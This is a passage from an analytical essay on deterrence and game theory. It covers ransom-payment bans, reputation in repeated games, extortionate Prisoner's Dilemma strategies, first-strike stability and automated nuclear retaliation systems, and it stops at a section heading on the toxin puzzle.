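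Secret payments tend to hide a real effect, because some payers are counted as refusers. Barbieri and Mete think that Italian officials used covert funds to pay intermediaries, and probably didn't stop immediately in 1991. Nwanze cites an AFP investigation alleging that the Nigerian government paid a large ransom for pupils and staff abducted from a Catholic school in November 2025. Suspicion can do damage even if nobody has paid. When a Syrian jihadist group released the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis in 2014 after talks with Qatar, everyone involved denied that a ransom was paid, but other kidnappers had reason to wonder whether one was. The records are also incomplete. Loertscher and Milton couldn't identify the captors of 27% of the 1,485 Westerners in their data, and families and governments often ask the press to keep kidnappings quiet.

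The timing of these policies also makes their effects hard to judge. The American policy hardened because kidnappings and hijackings were multiplying, and Britain is planning its ban amid worry about rising ransomware. A useful ban will look like a failure if attacks keep rising for the same reasons as before, while a government that acts at the peak of a wave will seem to have caused a decline that would have happened anyway.

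### The case for bans and the case against

The best argument for a ban is that ransoms pay for further crimes, so withholding them helps even if the ban deters no one. Uruguay's guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, which their Argentine counterparts could get from a single kidnapping. But Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?* summarises a study of two jihadist groups in West Africa between 2017 and 2023, in which ransoms led to more attacks only in some cases. A ban might also push organisations to prepare better. Jen Ellis, a member of the Ransomware Task Force, expects the British ban to do this, though she doubts that it will stop attacks unless it becomes much broader.

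However, a ban puts the burden on people who are already victims. A hospital that can't pay may take longer to recover, and a family may hide a kidnapping from the police in order to negotiate. Few governments would want to prosecute parents for ransoming a child. A narrow ban may also mostly move the attacks elsewhere.

Jenkins thinks catching kidnappers matters more than refusing to pay them. Within the United States, families routinely pay ransoms, often with the FBI's help, and kidnapping is still uncommon because kidnappers usually go to prison. But Detotto, McCannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of Marginal Deterrence*, found that more Italian hostages died when the penalty for kidnapping rose, because killing the hostage then added less to the sentence. Police can seldom arrest ransomware gangs. The British government believes most of the gangs are in Russia, beyond the reach of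 its police, so the case for cutting off criminals' income is stronger for ransomware than for kidnapping.

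## Do reputation and repeated dealings deter defectors and extortionists?

Repeated dealings can deter cheating without any special commitment device, because each party can respond later to what the other does now. Traders, neighbours and allies meet repeatedly, whereas a kidnapper usually deals with a family only once. However, an extortioner can also exploit repeated dealings.

### Punishing a cheat

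The standard model is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Player A's payoff is listed first in each pair.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play only once, each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both get 1 when they could have had 3. Now suppose there is no fixed last round, and each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let *w* be the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the present one, which falls if she is impatient or thinks the dealings may end. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − *w*). Defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, so cooperation holds if

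3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*),

which simplifies to *w* ≥ 1/2. A defector gains 2 once and loses 2 in every round afterwards, and at *w* = 1/2 all the later rounds together count for exactly as much as the present one.

This threat is subgame perfect, because once each player expects the other to defect, defecting is the best response. But two players stuck at a payoff of 1 a round have reason to forgive each other and start again, and a player who expects forgiveness has less to fear from defecting. A single misread move also ends cooperation for good. Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, is milder, but it deters defection only if the players are more patient. Someone who defects once and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 and loses 3 a round later, so *w* must be at least 2/3.

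The folk theorem generalises this result: sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them a higher average payoff than the others could hold them down to, which here is 1. Some of these patterns are exploitative. Suppose A defects every second round, B always cooperates, and any departure from this leads to permanent defection. A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. B still prefers this to getting 1 forever, and the arrangement is stable if both players' *w* is above about 0.84. Permanent mutual defection is stable too. Repetition thus makes punishment credible, but that punishment can sustain exploitation as well as fair arrangements.

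### The chain-store paradox

The arguments so far work only if there is no known last round. In *The chain store paradox*, Selten (1978) imagined a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. The payoffs used here follow a later version of the game.

| What happens | Newcomer gets | Chain store gets |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer stays out | 0 | 2 |
| Newcomer enters, store gives way | 0.5 | 0 |
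| Newcomer enters, store fights a price war | −0.5 | −1 |

With 20 towns, the store can't deter newcomers by fighting the first few, though that seems the obvious strategy. In the last town there is nobody left to deter, so the store gives way and the newcomer enters. A fight in the nineteenth town therefore can't affect the twentieth, so the store gives way there too, and the same argument applies to each earlier town in turn. Every newcomer enters, and the store gets nothing instead of 40. The same reasoning rules out cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds, and explains why Shavell and Spier's blackmail victim pays nothing when there is a known last round.

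Selten found the gap between this logic and plausible behaviour disturbing, and thought explaining it would require a theory of limited rationality. Two papers published together a few years later explained the gap with a smaller change in assumptions.

### How a little doubt restores deterrence

In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) keep the store rational but make the newcomers slightly unsure of its payoffs. Suppose the newcomers think there is a 1 in 10 chance that the store is a "fighter", which enjoys price wars and always starts one. Otherwise it is an ordinary store with the payoffs in the table.

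In the last town an ordinary store gives way, so the newcomer enters unless he puts the chance of a fighter above 1/2.

In the second-to-last town, an ordinary store has a reason to fight, since giving way would reveal that it is ordinary. But if ordinary stores always fought here, the last newcomer would learn nothing from a fight. He would still put the chance of a fighter at 1/10 and would enter. In equilibrium, an ordinary store therefore bluffs one time in nine. Fights then happen 20% of the time, half of them with real fighters, so a newcomer who has just seen a fight puts the chance of a fighter at 1/2 and does equally well by entering or staying out. He stays out half the time, which is worth 1 to the store on average, the same amount it lost by fighting.

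A 20% chance of a fight doesn't deter the second-last newcomer. But because bluffing has doubled the chance of a fight, he would have stayed out if his suspicion had started above 1/4 instead of at 1/10. Each additional town halves this threshold, to 1/8 with three towns left and 1/16 with four. Since 1/10 is above 1/16, the newcomer with four towns left stays out, and so does everyone before him. Seventeen of the 20 newcomers therefore stay out, and an ordinary store earns 34 from those towns without a fight. Even a suspicion of one in a thousand keeps newcomers out when more than ten towns remain.

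Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach much the same result with a store that never enjoys fighting. Their newcomers think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting. Milgrom and Roberts trace the paradox to the assumption of common knowledge: everyone knows the store is ordinary, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Kreps and Wilson add that deterrence can survive even if every newcomer knows the truth, as long as they aren't sure that the others know it. The store must also care enough about the future. With the payoffs above, an ordinary store that gives the next town a weight of less than 1/3 gives in at the first challenge.

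Milgrom and Roberts cite the "fighting ships" that shipping lines used to undercut new rivals in the early twentieth century. They also cite the price wars that Procter & Gamble faced when it brought Folgers coffee to the eastern United States, which may have kept Folgers out of New York City. These cases fit the model but do little to test it, because it is hard to show that a firm cut its prices to deter future entrants and not just to beat the current one.

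Similar arithmetic applies to extortion. The target in the earlier ransom example loses 100 by refusing and 30 by paying, so building a reputation for refusal costs it an extra 70. Each later demand that the reputation prevents saves 30, so it has to prevent at least three. Refusing might well be worthwhile for a shopkeeper who expects a demand every week, but probably not for a firm that expects one ransomware attack a decade.

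### When reputation fails

Kreps and Wilson also consider a single challenger who returns repeatedly and has its own reputation to protect. Each side then keeps fighting in the hope that the other will give in first, even though both can be almost certain of losses in the short run. A gang and a stubborn shopkeeper could easily end up in this position.

Outside information can also erode a reputation. In *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, Dilmé and Kolb (2025) assume that news about the store's true type arrives after every round, whatever the store does. A longer future makes a tough reputation more valuable but also gives newcomers more time to learn the store's type. They find that deterrence survives over long horizons only if the cost of fighting is low enough. Above a certain cost, the first newcomer enters if he initially thinks the store is unlikely to be tough, however many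 rounds remain.

*Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (Adolph and Wolfstetter, 1996) replaces the store that enjoys fighting with one that rationally chooses what to commit to, and lets newcomers occasionally misread the commitment. An ordinary store would announce the same plan as a committed one, so newcomers learn nothing from the announcement. In the last town where the committed store plans to fight, the newcomer still knows nothing more and enters. The store gains nothing by fighting there, so it drops that fight from its plan. The same reasoning then removes each earlier fight, until newcomers enter every town and nobody fights. This suggests that a rational defender's bluff works only if some other defenders really would fight at a loss, perhaps out of the anger that Dufwenberg and colleagues describe.

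### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Until 2012, most game theorists assumed that neither player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma could force an unequal split on the other. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved otherwise. They found strategies, which they called zero-determinant strategies after the mathematics of the proof, that tie the two players' average scores together. In the extortionate kind, if *s*ₓ is the extortioner's average score and *s*ᵧ the victim's,

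*s*ₓ − 1 = χ(*s*ᵧ − 1).

Each player's surplus is what it earns above the 1 it would get from mutual defection. The extortioner chooses a factor χ, and its surplus is always χ times the victim's. The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round. One such strategy, with χ = 3, works as follows.

| Last round | Extortioner's surplus | Victim's surplus | Extortioner's minus 3 × victim's | Extortioner's next move |
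|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | Switches to defecting with chance 4/26 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | Switches to defecting with chance 13/26 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 4 | −1 | +7 | Switches to cooperating with chance 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | Keeps defecting |

The chance of switching is proportional to the number in the fourth column, with negative numbers for switches to defecting and positive ones for switches to cooperating. Over a long game the two kinds of switch must balance, because a player can't stop cooperating twice without starting again in between. The numbers in the fourth column therefore average zero, so the extortioner's surplus averages three times the victim's. This holds whatever strategy the victim uses, and Press and Dyson prove that a longer memory wouldn't help the victim either.

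The victim can raise his own score only by raising the extortioner's three times as much. His best reply is to cooperate in every round. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 3.73 points a round, while the victim averages 1.91. If the victim always defects, both average 1. As the multiplier χ (3 in this example) rises, the victim's best score falls towards 1, so he has less reason to cooperate. At χ = 1 the split is fair, and tit for tat is one such strategy.

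Press and Dyson simulated a victim that adjusted its play in small steps towards a higher score. With χ = 5, it ended up cooperating fully in every run, scoring 1.59 to the extortioner's 3.94. A victim who thinks the extortioner might change course has a reason to refuse. When χ is 3, refusing lowers his score by 0.91 a round but hers by 2.73, which may lead her to offer better terms. If she has fixed her strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch", refusing gains him nothing.

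Whether this is extortion depends on the default, as it did with protection money. The victim does better under the arrangement than under mutual defection, so if that is the default, the extortioner is only driving a hard bargain. If the default is mutual cooperation, with a payoff of 3 each, the victim is accepting less to avoid punishment.

### Whether people give in

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 German students each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The students didn't know how long the game would last or what they were playing against. Thirty of them faced an extortionate program, with χ set at 3 or 1.5. The other 30 faced a generous program that gave them a similar financial incentive to cooperate but wasn't designed to finish ahead.

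| | Against extortion | Against generosity |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which students cooperated | 34.2% | 67.7% |
| Students who cooperated in all of the last ten rounds | under 14% | over 63% |
| Students who never cooperated in the last ten rounds | one in three | 1 in 30 |
| Program's earnings per round | 19.2 to 20.8 cents | 23.5 to 23.7 cents |

The extortionate programs earned more than their human partners but less than the generous programs did. When students resisted the stronger extortioner by cooperating 10% less often, they each lost about 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9 cents.

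Hilbe and colleagues interpret the students' refusals to cooperate as punishment for unfairness, and more than half of the students said that equality had affected their decisions. Some of the refusals may have been imitation. Students cooperated 81% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22% of the time otherwise, and an extortionate program gives them less cooperation to copy. The students also could not know that the program would never change, and refusing would have been sensible against a person who might.

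Extortion between people pays in some settings. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, which gave some players more power than their partners, 13 of the 29 stronger players extorted. They earned 27.1 cents a round, compared with 22.1 for the stronger players who didn't, while their partners earned 16.1. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortioners earned less than generous players until the experimenters added a €10 bonus. They also didn't soften when their partners retaliated. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people often try to extort but succeed only in games where giving in is part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempt destroys cooperation. People seem to yield when the extortioner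 has leverage and otherwise resist, even at a loss.

### Why extortioners don't take over

Extortion does badly in a population where successful strategies spread, because extortioners eventually meet each other, end up defecting forever, and earn 1 each per round. With χ = 3, a lone cooperator among them earns 1.91 per round, so cooperators multiply. An extortioner can still do well among cooperators, but the more extortioners there are, the less each one earns. Hilbe and colleagues note that extortion lasts only if the extortioners are stubborn or change their strategies more slowly than their partners.

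Some strategies resist extortion while still cooperating. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* describes one called CAPRI, which bases each move on the previous three rounds, cooperates with copies of itself and never lets a partner come out ahead in the long run. In simulations it displaced its competitors under a wide range of conditions. But Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* and found that no single strategy did well in all of them, so a winner in one set of simulations may do poorly in another.

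### Punishment in groups

Withdrawing cooperation is a less effective deterrent when there are more than two players. Suppose ten people can each put €1 into a pot every round, and the pot grows by half before they share it equally. If everyone pays, each gains 50 cents a round. Someone who keeps his euro while the other nine pay gains €1.35. If everyone stops paying after the first cheat, each member needs a *w* of at least 0.63 to stay honest, compared with 0.33 in a group of two. The punishment also hurts members who didn't cheat, and a large group is more likely to trigger it by accident. If each member slips up 1% of the time, a pair has a slip in about 2% of rounds and a group of ten in nearly 10%.

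Punishing only the cheat would be better, but somebody has to volunteer to do it. Suppose a trader gains 4 each time he cheats the nine others in his group, who lose 2 each. Any of them can boycott him, which costs the boycotter 1 and the trader 3. Two boycotters are enough to stop him. One acting alone would pay 1 without stopping him, and a third would pay 1 for no added benefit. The outcome is therefore stable when exactly two people boycott and the other seven benefit, and also when nobody boycotts. The same free-riding makes people refuse ransoms too rarely. The group could punish members who fail to punish, but somebody would have to volunteer for that too.

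A coalition can solve the problem if its members can commit to acting together. Two traders who agree in advance to boycott any cheat spend 2 between them and save 4. The whole group could also share the expense through a common fund, at about 0.22 each, if it can exclude people who don't contribute. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) proposes research into similar arrangements in which AI agents would learn to reward and penalise one another, directly or through a pool.

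Extortion is also harder in larger groups. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* extends Press and Dyson's method to groups and finds that fixing one's own share becomes harder as the number of players grows. But groups can also extort each other. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports an experiment in which several groups had to reach a shared target. People tended to elect representatives who held back their own group's contributions and got the other groups to make up the difference.

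An outsider can extort by threatening to reward somebody else, without threatening to hurt anyone directly. Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025) analyse this strategy in *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*. Suppose a supplier earns 2 by delivering parts that are worth 10 to a factory. An outsider binds itself to pay the supplier 3 for not delivering, unless the factory pays a fee. The factory would rather pay any fee below 10 than lose the parts, and if it pays, the outsider owes the supplier nothing. This works only if the commitment is binding, and Ramírez and colleagues warn that automated contracts on blockchains could make it so. However, the factory may be able to keep the parts for less by offering the supplier slightly more than 1 on top of the 2 it already earns. The outsider would then have to promise the supplier far more than 3 before it could charge the factory anything close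 to 10.

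## When does the prospect of retaliation prevent a first strike?

Repeated dealings deter cheating only while the injured party can still respond. A first strike is an attack meant to disable an adversary before it can attack or retaliate, so it may leave nobody able to punish the attacker. The possibility of a first strike also gives peaceful states a reason to attack, because a state that expects an attack may prefer to strike first.

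### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. The table gives the payoffs for two armed states in the same position, with A's payoff first.

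| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 4, 4 | −10, 3 |
| **A strikes** | 3, −10 | −5, −5 |

Neither state wants a war, since attacking a peaceful neighbour is worth 3 and leaving it alone is worth 4. But a state that waits while the other strikes loses 10. If A thinks B will strike with probability *q*, waiting is worth 4 − 14*q* on average and striking is worth 3 − 8*q*. Waiting is therefore best only if

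4 − 14*q* ≥ 3 − 8*q*,

which simplifies to *q* ≤ 1/6. A state that puts the chance of an attack at 20% should strike, even though it would rather have peace and thinks the other side will probably keep it.

Schelling found that if both sides calculate coolly and know the risks, mutual fear makes war certain once the risk of an attack through error or madness passes a threshold, rather than gradually making each side more likely to attack. Suppose each side's risk is 10%. That is below the threshold of 1/6, so neither attacks on purpose, and each knows that the other has no reason to. The chance of war stays at 19%, the chance that at least one of them attacks through error or madness. If A's risk rises to 20%, B does better to strike deliberately. A can see this and strikes too, so war becomes certain.

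Warning systems bring back the gradual spiral. Tuning a system to miss fewer bombers usually makes it flag more seagulls as bombers, so a state that feels threatened accepts a higher risk of launching on a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and does the same. Suppose each side starts with a 2% chance of a mistaken launch and adds half the chance it sees on the other side. Both settle at 4%. If each adds nine-tenths instead, both settle at 20%, which is high enough to make a deliberate attack the better choice.

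Both sides would be safer if their warning systems were less sensitive, but they would struggle to verify an agreement to make them so, because sensitivity depends partly on how long commanders will wait to be sure of an attack. Schelling suggests that a state might gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compares this to two business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

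### Forces that can strike back

The more usual remedy is a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. Suppose enough of each side's weapons would survive to cut the payoff from striking a waiting opponent from 3 to −2. The expected payoff from striking is then −2 − 3*q*, and waiting is best as long as *q* is at most 6/11, or about 55%. So a state can do better by waiting even if it thinks an attack is more likely than not, although the surviving weapons don't reduce the harm it would suffer if attacked.

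Deterrence, then, depends on how much each side would have left after an attack. Schelling points out that in a Western gunfight either man can kill the other, so both are in a hurry to shoot. If each could be sure of living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first. By the same reasoning, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 with a 10% chance of surviving.

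Protecting missiles therefore stabilises the balance more than protecting cities does, and each side has reason to hope that the other's missile submarines are hard to find. Limits on missile numbers can also destabilise the balance. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate effectively, and each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying one of them.

| Missiles the defender starts with | Missiles the attacker must fire to leave only 100 | Ratio |
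|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1 to 1 |
| 400 | 800 | 2 to 1 |
| 800 | 2,400 | 3 to 1 |

When both sides have larger arsenals, a side that cheats has to hide far more missiles to gain an advantage. Schelling didn't consider this a general argument for arms races, since it assumes that the attacker fires everything at once and leaves out every danger except surprise attack.

In the late 1950s many people thought that nuclear weapons on both sides had made a major war almost impossible. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, argued that they were confusing the power to destroy an enemy with the power to do so after being attacked. The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, had written that even with 10,000 missiles Russia would be mad to attack an America that had ten bombers and ten hydrogen bombs. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers stood in separate shelters that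 could withstand anything short of a direct hit, the chance of one surviving such an attack would be about one in a million.

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences and destroy targets that may be sheltered. If each weapon had an 80% chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles, only about a third would destroy their targets. Measures that help a force clear one hurdle tend to make another harder. Submarines are good at surviving, but orders may not reach them. Spreading bombers over more bases helps for a while, but a missile costing $16 million could destroy an unprotected squadron worth half a billion. Even allowing for misses, Wohlstetter put the attacker's cost advantage at ten to one or better.

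Wohlstetter predicted that many countries might acquire nuclear weapons without being able to deter a major nuclear attack. Missile submarines, which entered service after he wrote, have made it much easier for the few countries that can afford them to keep nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike. His argument applies more strongly to states that have small arsenals and are close to their enemies.

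Some weapons make an attack more likely. The United States was preparing to station Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, within easy reach of Soviet forces. The missiles used liquid oxygen, which had to be loaded shortly before launch, so they would be slow to fire. Press reports suggested that they would also have no bomb-resistant shelters. They would probably not survive an attack, but they could do great damage if used first, so a Soviet planner might reasonably conclude that they were meant for a first strike.

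Such weapons weaken deterrence because the other side gains by destroying them and because their presence makes it expect an attack. If that gain raises its payoff for striking first from −2 to 2, the highest chance of attack at which it should still wait falls from 6/11 to 2/7, while its estimate of that chance rises. Schelling therefore thought that exposed weapons were the best candidates for arms control, and that each side might sensibly ask the other to protect its missiles better.

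### When each side doubts the other

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, show that very small doubts can be enough to cause war between two states that both prefer peace. In their model, each side has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of how much peace is worth. Equally armed states then stay at peace only if waiting is the better choice against an opponent with a 50% chance of attacking. By contrast, Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, finds it far-fetched that two states would go to war only because they failed to coordinate on an outcome they both wanted. They might simply tell each other that they prefer peace.

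The reason is that a state whose reading fell below a certain threshold would attack whatever it expected the other to do. A state whose reading is just above that threshold has to allow a roughly even chance that the other's is below it. If it wouldn't wait at those odds, it attacks too. This raises the other state's threshold, and so on, until states attack at readings that would have left both content with peace. The result holds even when the readings are almost perfect. But the model leaves out communication, so it doesn't refute Fearon's suggestion that talking would help.

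In the first-strike game, a state with vulnerable forces should wait only if the chance of attack is at most 1/6, so peace wouldn't hold under these doubts. With forces that can strike back, the limit is 6/11, which is just high enough for peace to hold. The next table keeps the payoff for peace at 4 and adds two cases.

| Weapons | Striking first | Both strike | Being struck first | Highest chance of attack at which waiting is best |
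|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable to a first strike | 3 | −5 | −10 | 17% |
| Able to strike back | −2 | −5 | −10 | 55% |
| More firepower, mostly hurting whoever is struck first | −3 | −6 | −14 | 47% |
| Enough to ruin both sides whoever starts | −98 | −99 | −100 | 99% |

In the third row, the limit falls below one half even though extra firepower makes every kind of war worse than in the second row, including for the attacker. This happens because the extra firepower does the most harm to a side caught unready. Chassang and Padró i Miquel distinguish a predatory motive, the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent, from a preemptive one, the gain from not being caught unready. Weapons reduce the predatory motive but may increase the preemptive one. When they are destructive enough that the order of attack hardly matters, as in the last row, both motives shrink.

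They offer this as a way to reconcile two common beliefs, that nuclear weapons helped keep the peace in the Cold War and that semi-automatic weapons fuel civil wars in Africa. The explanation is plausible, but they don't test it against data on actual conflicts. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) also finds, in a different model, that making conflict costlier doesn't always make it less likely.

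By the same reasoning, peace may hold between unequal states where two equals would have fought, because a much stronger state has little to fear from a surprise attack and a much weaker one has little to gain by launching it. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to make conquest unattractive. Peacekeepers who arrive late can help too. The prospect of an early end to the fighting weakens the punishment for starting it, but when states don't trust each other's judgement, it also makes being attacked less terrible and so reduces the urge to strike first.

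### When a rival is growing stronger

So far the value of peace has stayed at 4, but Wohlstetter warned that it could fall. A government facing defeat in a smaller war, or a revolt among its allies, could see a nuclear attack as the smaller risk. If the value of peace fell below −2 in the game with surviving forces, a state would do better to strike even if it were sure the other would wait.

Fearon shows how this can happen without any misunderstanding or anyone changing their mind. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 a year, and each values a share at 90% of what the same share would be worth a year earlier. A war would settle the division permanently and reduce each state's payoff by 2. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only a 30% chance from next year on.

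If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70% of a stream worth 10, minus the cost of 2, which comes to 5. If it waits, fighting next year will be worth only 1, so it will have to accept as little as 0.1 a year from then on. Even if the rising state hands over everything this year, the declining state gets 1 now and a stream worth 0.9 later. That total of 1.9 is less than the 5 it expects from fighting, so it attacks.

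The rising state can expect only 1 from the war, so it would accept any permanent share above 0.1 a year, while the declining state would accept any above 0.5. A permanent split of 0.3 for the rising state and 0.7 for its rival would therefore leave both better off than war, but nobody can enforce it. Next year the rising state will be able to demand 0.9, and it cannot bind itself not to. The declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it is certain that its rival would never attack it.

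Threatening retaliation has a limited effect here. In this example, the damage war would do to the declining state has to rise from 2 to more than 6 before that state prefers to wait. Greater damage makes fighting now less attractive, but it also makes fighting later less attractive, which lets the rising state demand still more. A commitment by the rising state to restrain itself would help. Fearon suggests that it might give away some of its new strength. He sees an example in the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

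German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's growing army would let it press harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. A Russian promise of restraint would have done little to reassure them, since Russia could break it once it was strong enough. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doesn't claim that it caused the war by itself, since Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the argument to states that expect a rival to build superintelligent AI first.

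A large advantage in striking first can also rule out agreements. Suppose the attacker in a war over something worth 1 wins 60% of the time, whichever side it is, and fighting does 0.05 of damage to each side. Each can expect 0.55 from attacking, so each needs at least 0.55 to keep the peace, and together they need more than the 1 available. If the damage is 0.15, each needs only 0.45 and a deal is possible. Tit for tat doesn't help, because the victim may not survive to the next round. Fearon doubts that states often face such an extreme case. Even the leaders of 1914, who believed strongly in attacking first, had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage more likely narrows the range of possible deals, which makes other disputes harder to settle.

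### Automatic retaliation

A second-strike capability is useless if nobody gives the order to retaliate. An attack might kill the leaders or cut their communications, and an adversary might doubt that surviving leaders would retaliate after their country was destroyed. An automatic system seems to avoid both problems. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a "doomsday machine" that nobody can switch off and that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country. But the machine can't deter an attack, because the Soviets haven't yet told anyone about it.

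The real Soviet system, Perimeter or "Dead Hand", was less automatic. Once somebody had activated it, according to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to a junior official in a protected bunker. Perimeter therefore made retaliation possible even if the leadership was dead or out of contact, but left the final decision to a person. It may still be in use in some form. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs a similar system.

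Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision, while others read that a computer would launch automatically. In both versions, intelligence agencies confirmed that the order was real.

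| | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 members of parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of automation on the perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12.3 percentage points | Significant increase | None, about 39% in both versions |
| Effect on support for defying the threat | Significant fall | No significant effect | Down about 9 points |
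| Effect on the perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up over 13 points | Significant increase | No significant effect |

In the first study, 20% of those who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of the others. The automated threat had a weaker effect on willingness to back down in the second study, possibly because that study dropped the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would have the final say. The members of parliament, who each read both versions in random order, were less willing to defy the automated threat but didn't think it any more likely to be carried out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the members may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought an automated threat would be easier to cite as an excuse for backing down.

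The public's answers are also harder to interpret than they look. As with the secret ballot, a threat deters only through the risk that defiance adds. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of a launch after defiance by 12 points and the perceived chance of an accidental launch without defiance by 13, so it should not have strengthened deterrence. Perhaps people who feared an accident hoped that giving way would end the crisis and get the system switched off.

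The experiments also concern a threat made in support of an invasion, which people have good reason to doubt. A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on one's own country is much easier to believe even without automation, so automation probably adds less. Participants were also told that the machine was on, whereas a real adversary would have no such confirmation.

This uncertain gain has to be weighed against the risk of a false alarm. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an incoming American strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning a computer error and didn't pass it on. A machine programmed to respond to that warning would have launched. Perimeter checked for signs of an actual explosion, so the same error should not have set it off. The system in the experiment would be far more dangerous because it reacts to early warning of missiles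 or aircraft.

Suppose the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 a year. An automatic system can at most eliminate that risk, so it makes war less likely only if its chance of launching by mistake is below 1 in 1,000 a year. That is hard to establish for a system nobody can test in a real nuclear war, and the better deterrence already works, the smaller the error rate has to be. A rival that knows about the system must also include the chance of a mistaken launch in *q*, which makes striking first more attractive.

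Keeping a person in charge doesn't eliminate the risk. Schwartz and Horowitz note that people tend to trust computers too much, so the next officer in Petrov's position might believe a false alarm. Hackers could trigger an automatic system to start a war between their enemies, or disable it before an attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that an American defence law for 2025 calls for human involvement in nuclear decisions, and that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. Britain and France have also made some commitment to human control, but Russia has not.

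## Is it rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

A person with the final say over retaliation may have to decide after an attack, when deterrence has already failed. Suppose a state would lose 100 units of value in an attack and another 20, through fallout and further fighting, if it retaliated. The chance of an attack is 1% if the state sincerely intends to retaliate and 50% if it doesn't. Forming the intention cuts its expected loss from 50 to 1.2. But once an attack has happened, the state loses 120 if it retaliates and only 100 if it doesn't.

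Three claims about this state all seem true, but they are hard to hold together:

1. It is rational to form the intention to retaliate, because the intention deters.
2. After an attack it is irrational to retaliate, because retaliating adds to the loss and gains nothing.
3. A rational agent can't sincerely intend to do something that it knows it will have good reason not to do.

If all three are true, a rational state can't form the very intention that it would be rational to form.

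The puzzle arises only in the fairly special case where a bluff would fail and the threatener would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. If the adversary couldn't see through a bluff, bluffing would be enough. Even a little doubt about the threatener's motives can deter an adversary, as it did for the chain store. Retaliating might also benefit the state by protecting its reputation.

### The toxin puzzle

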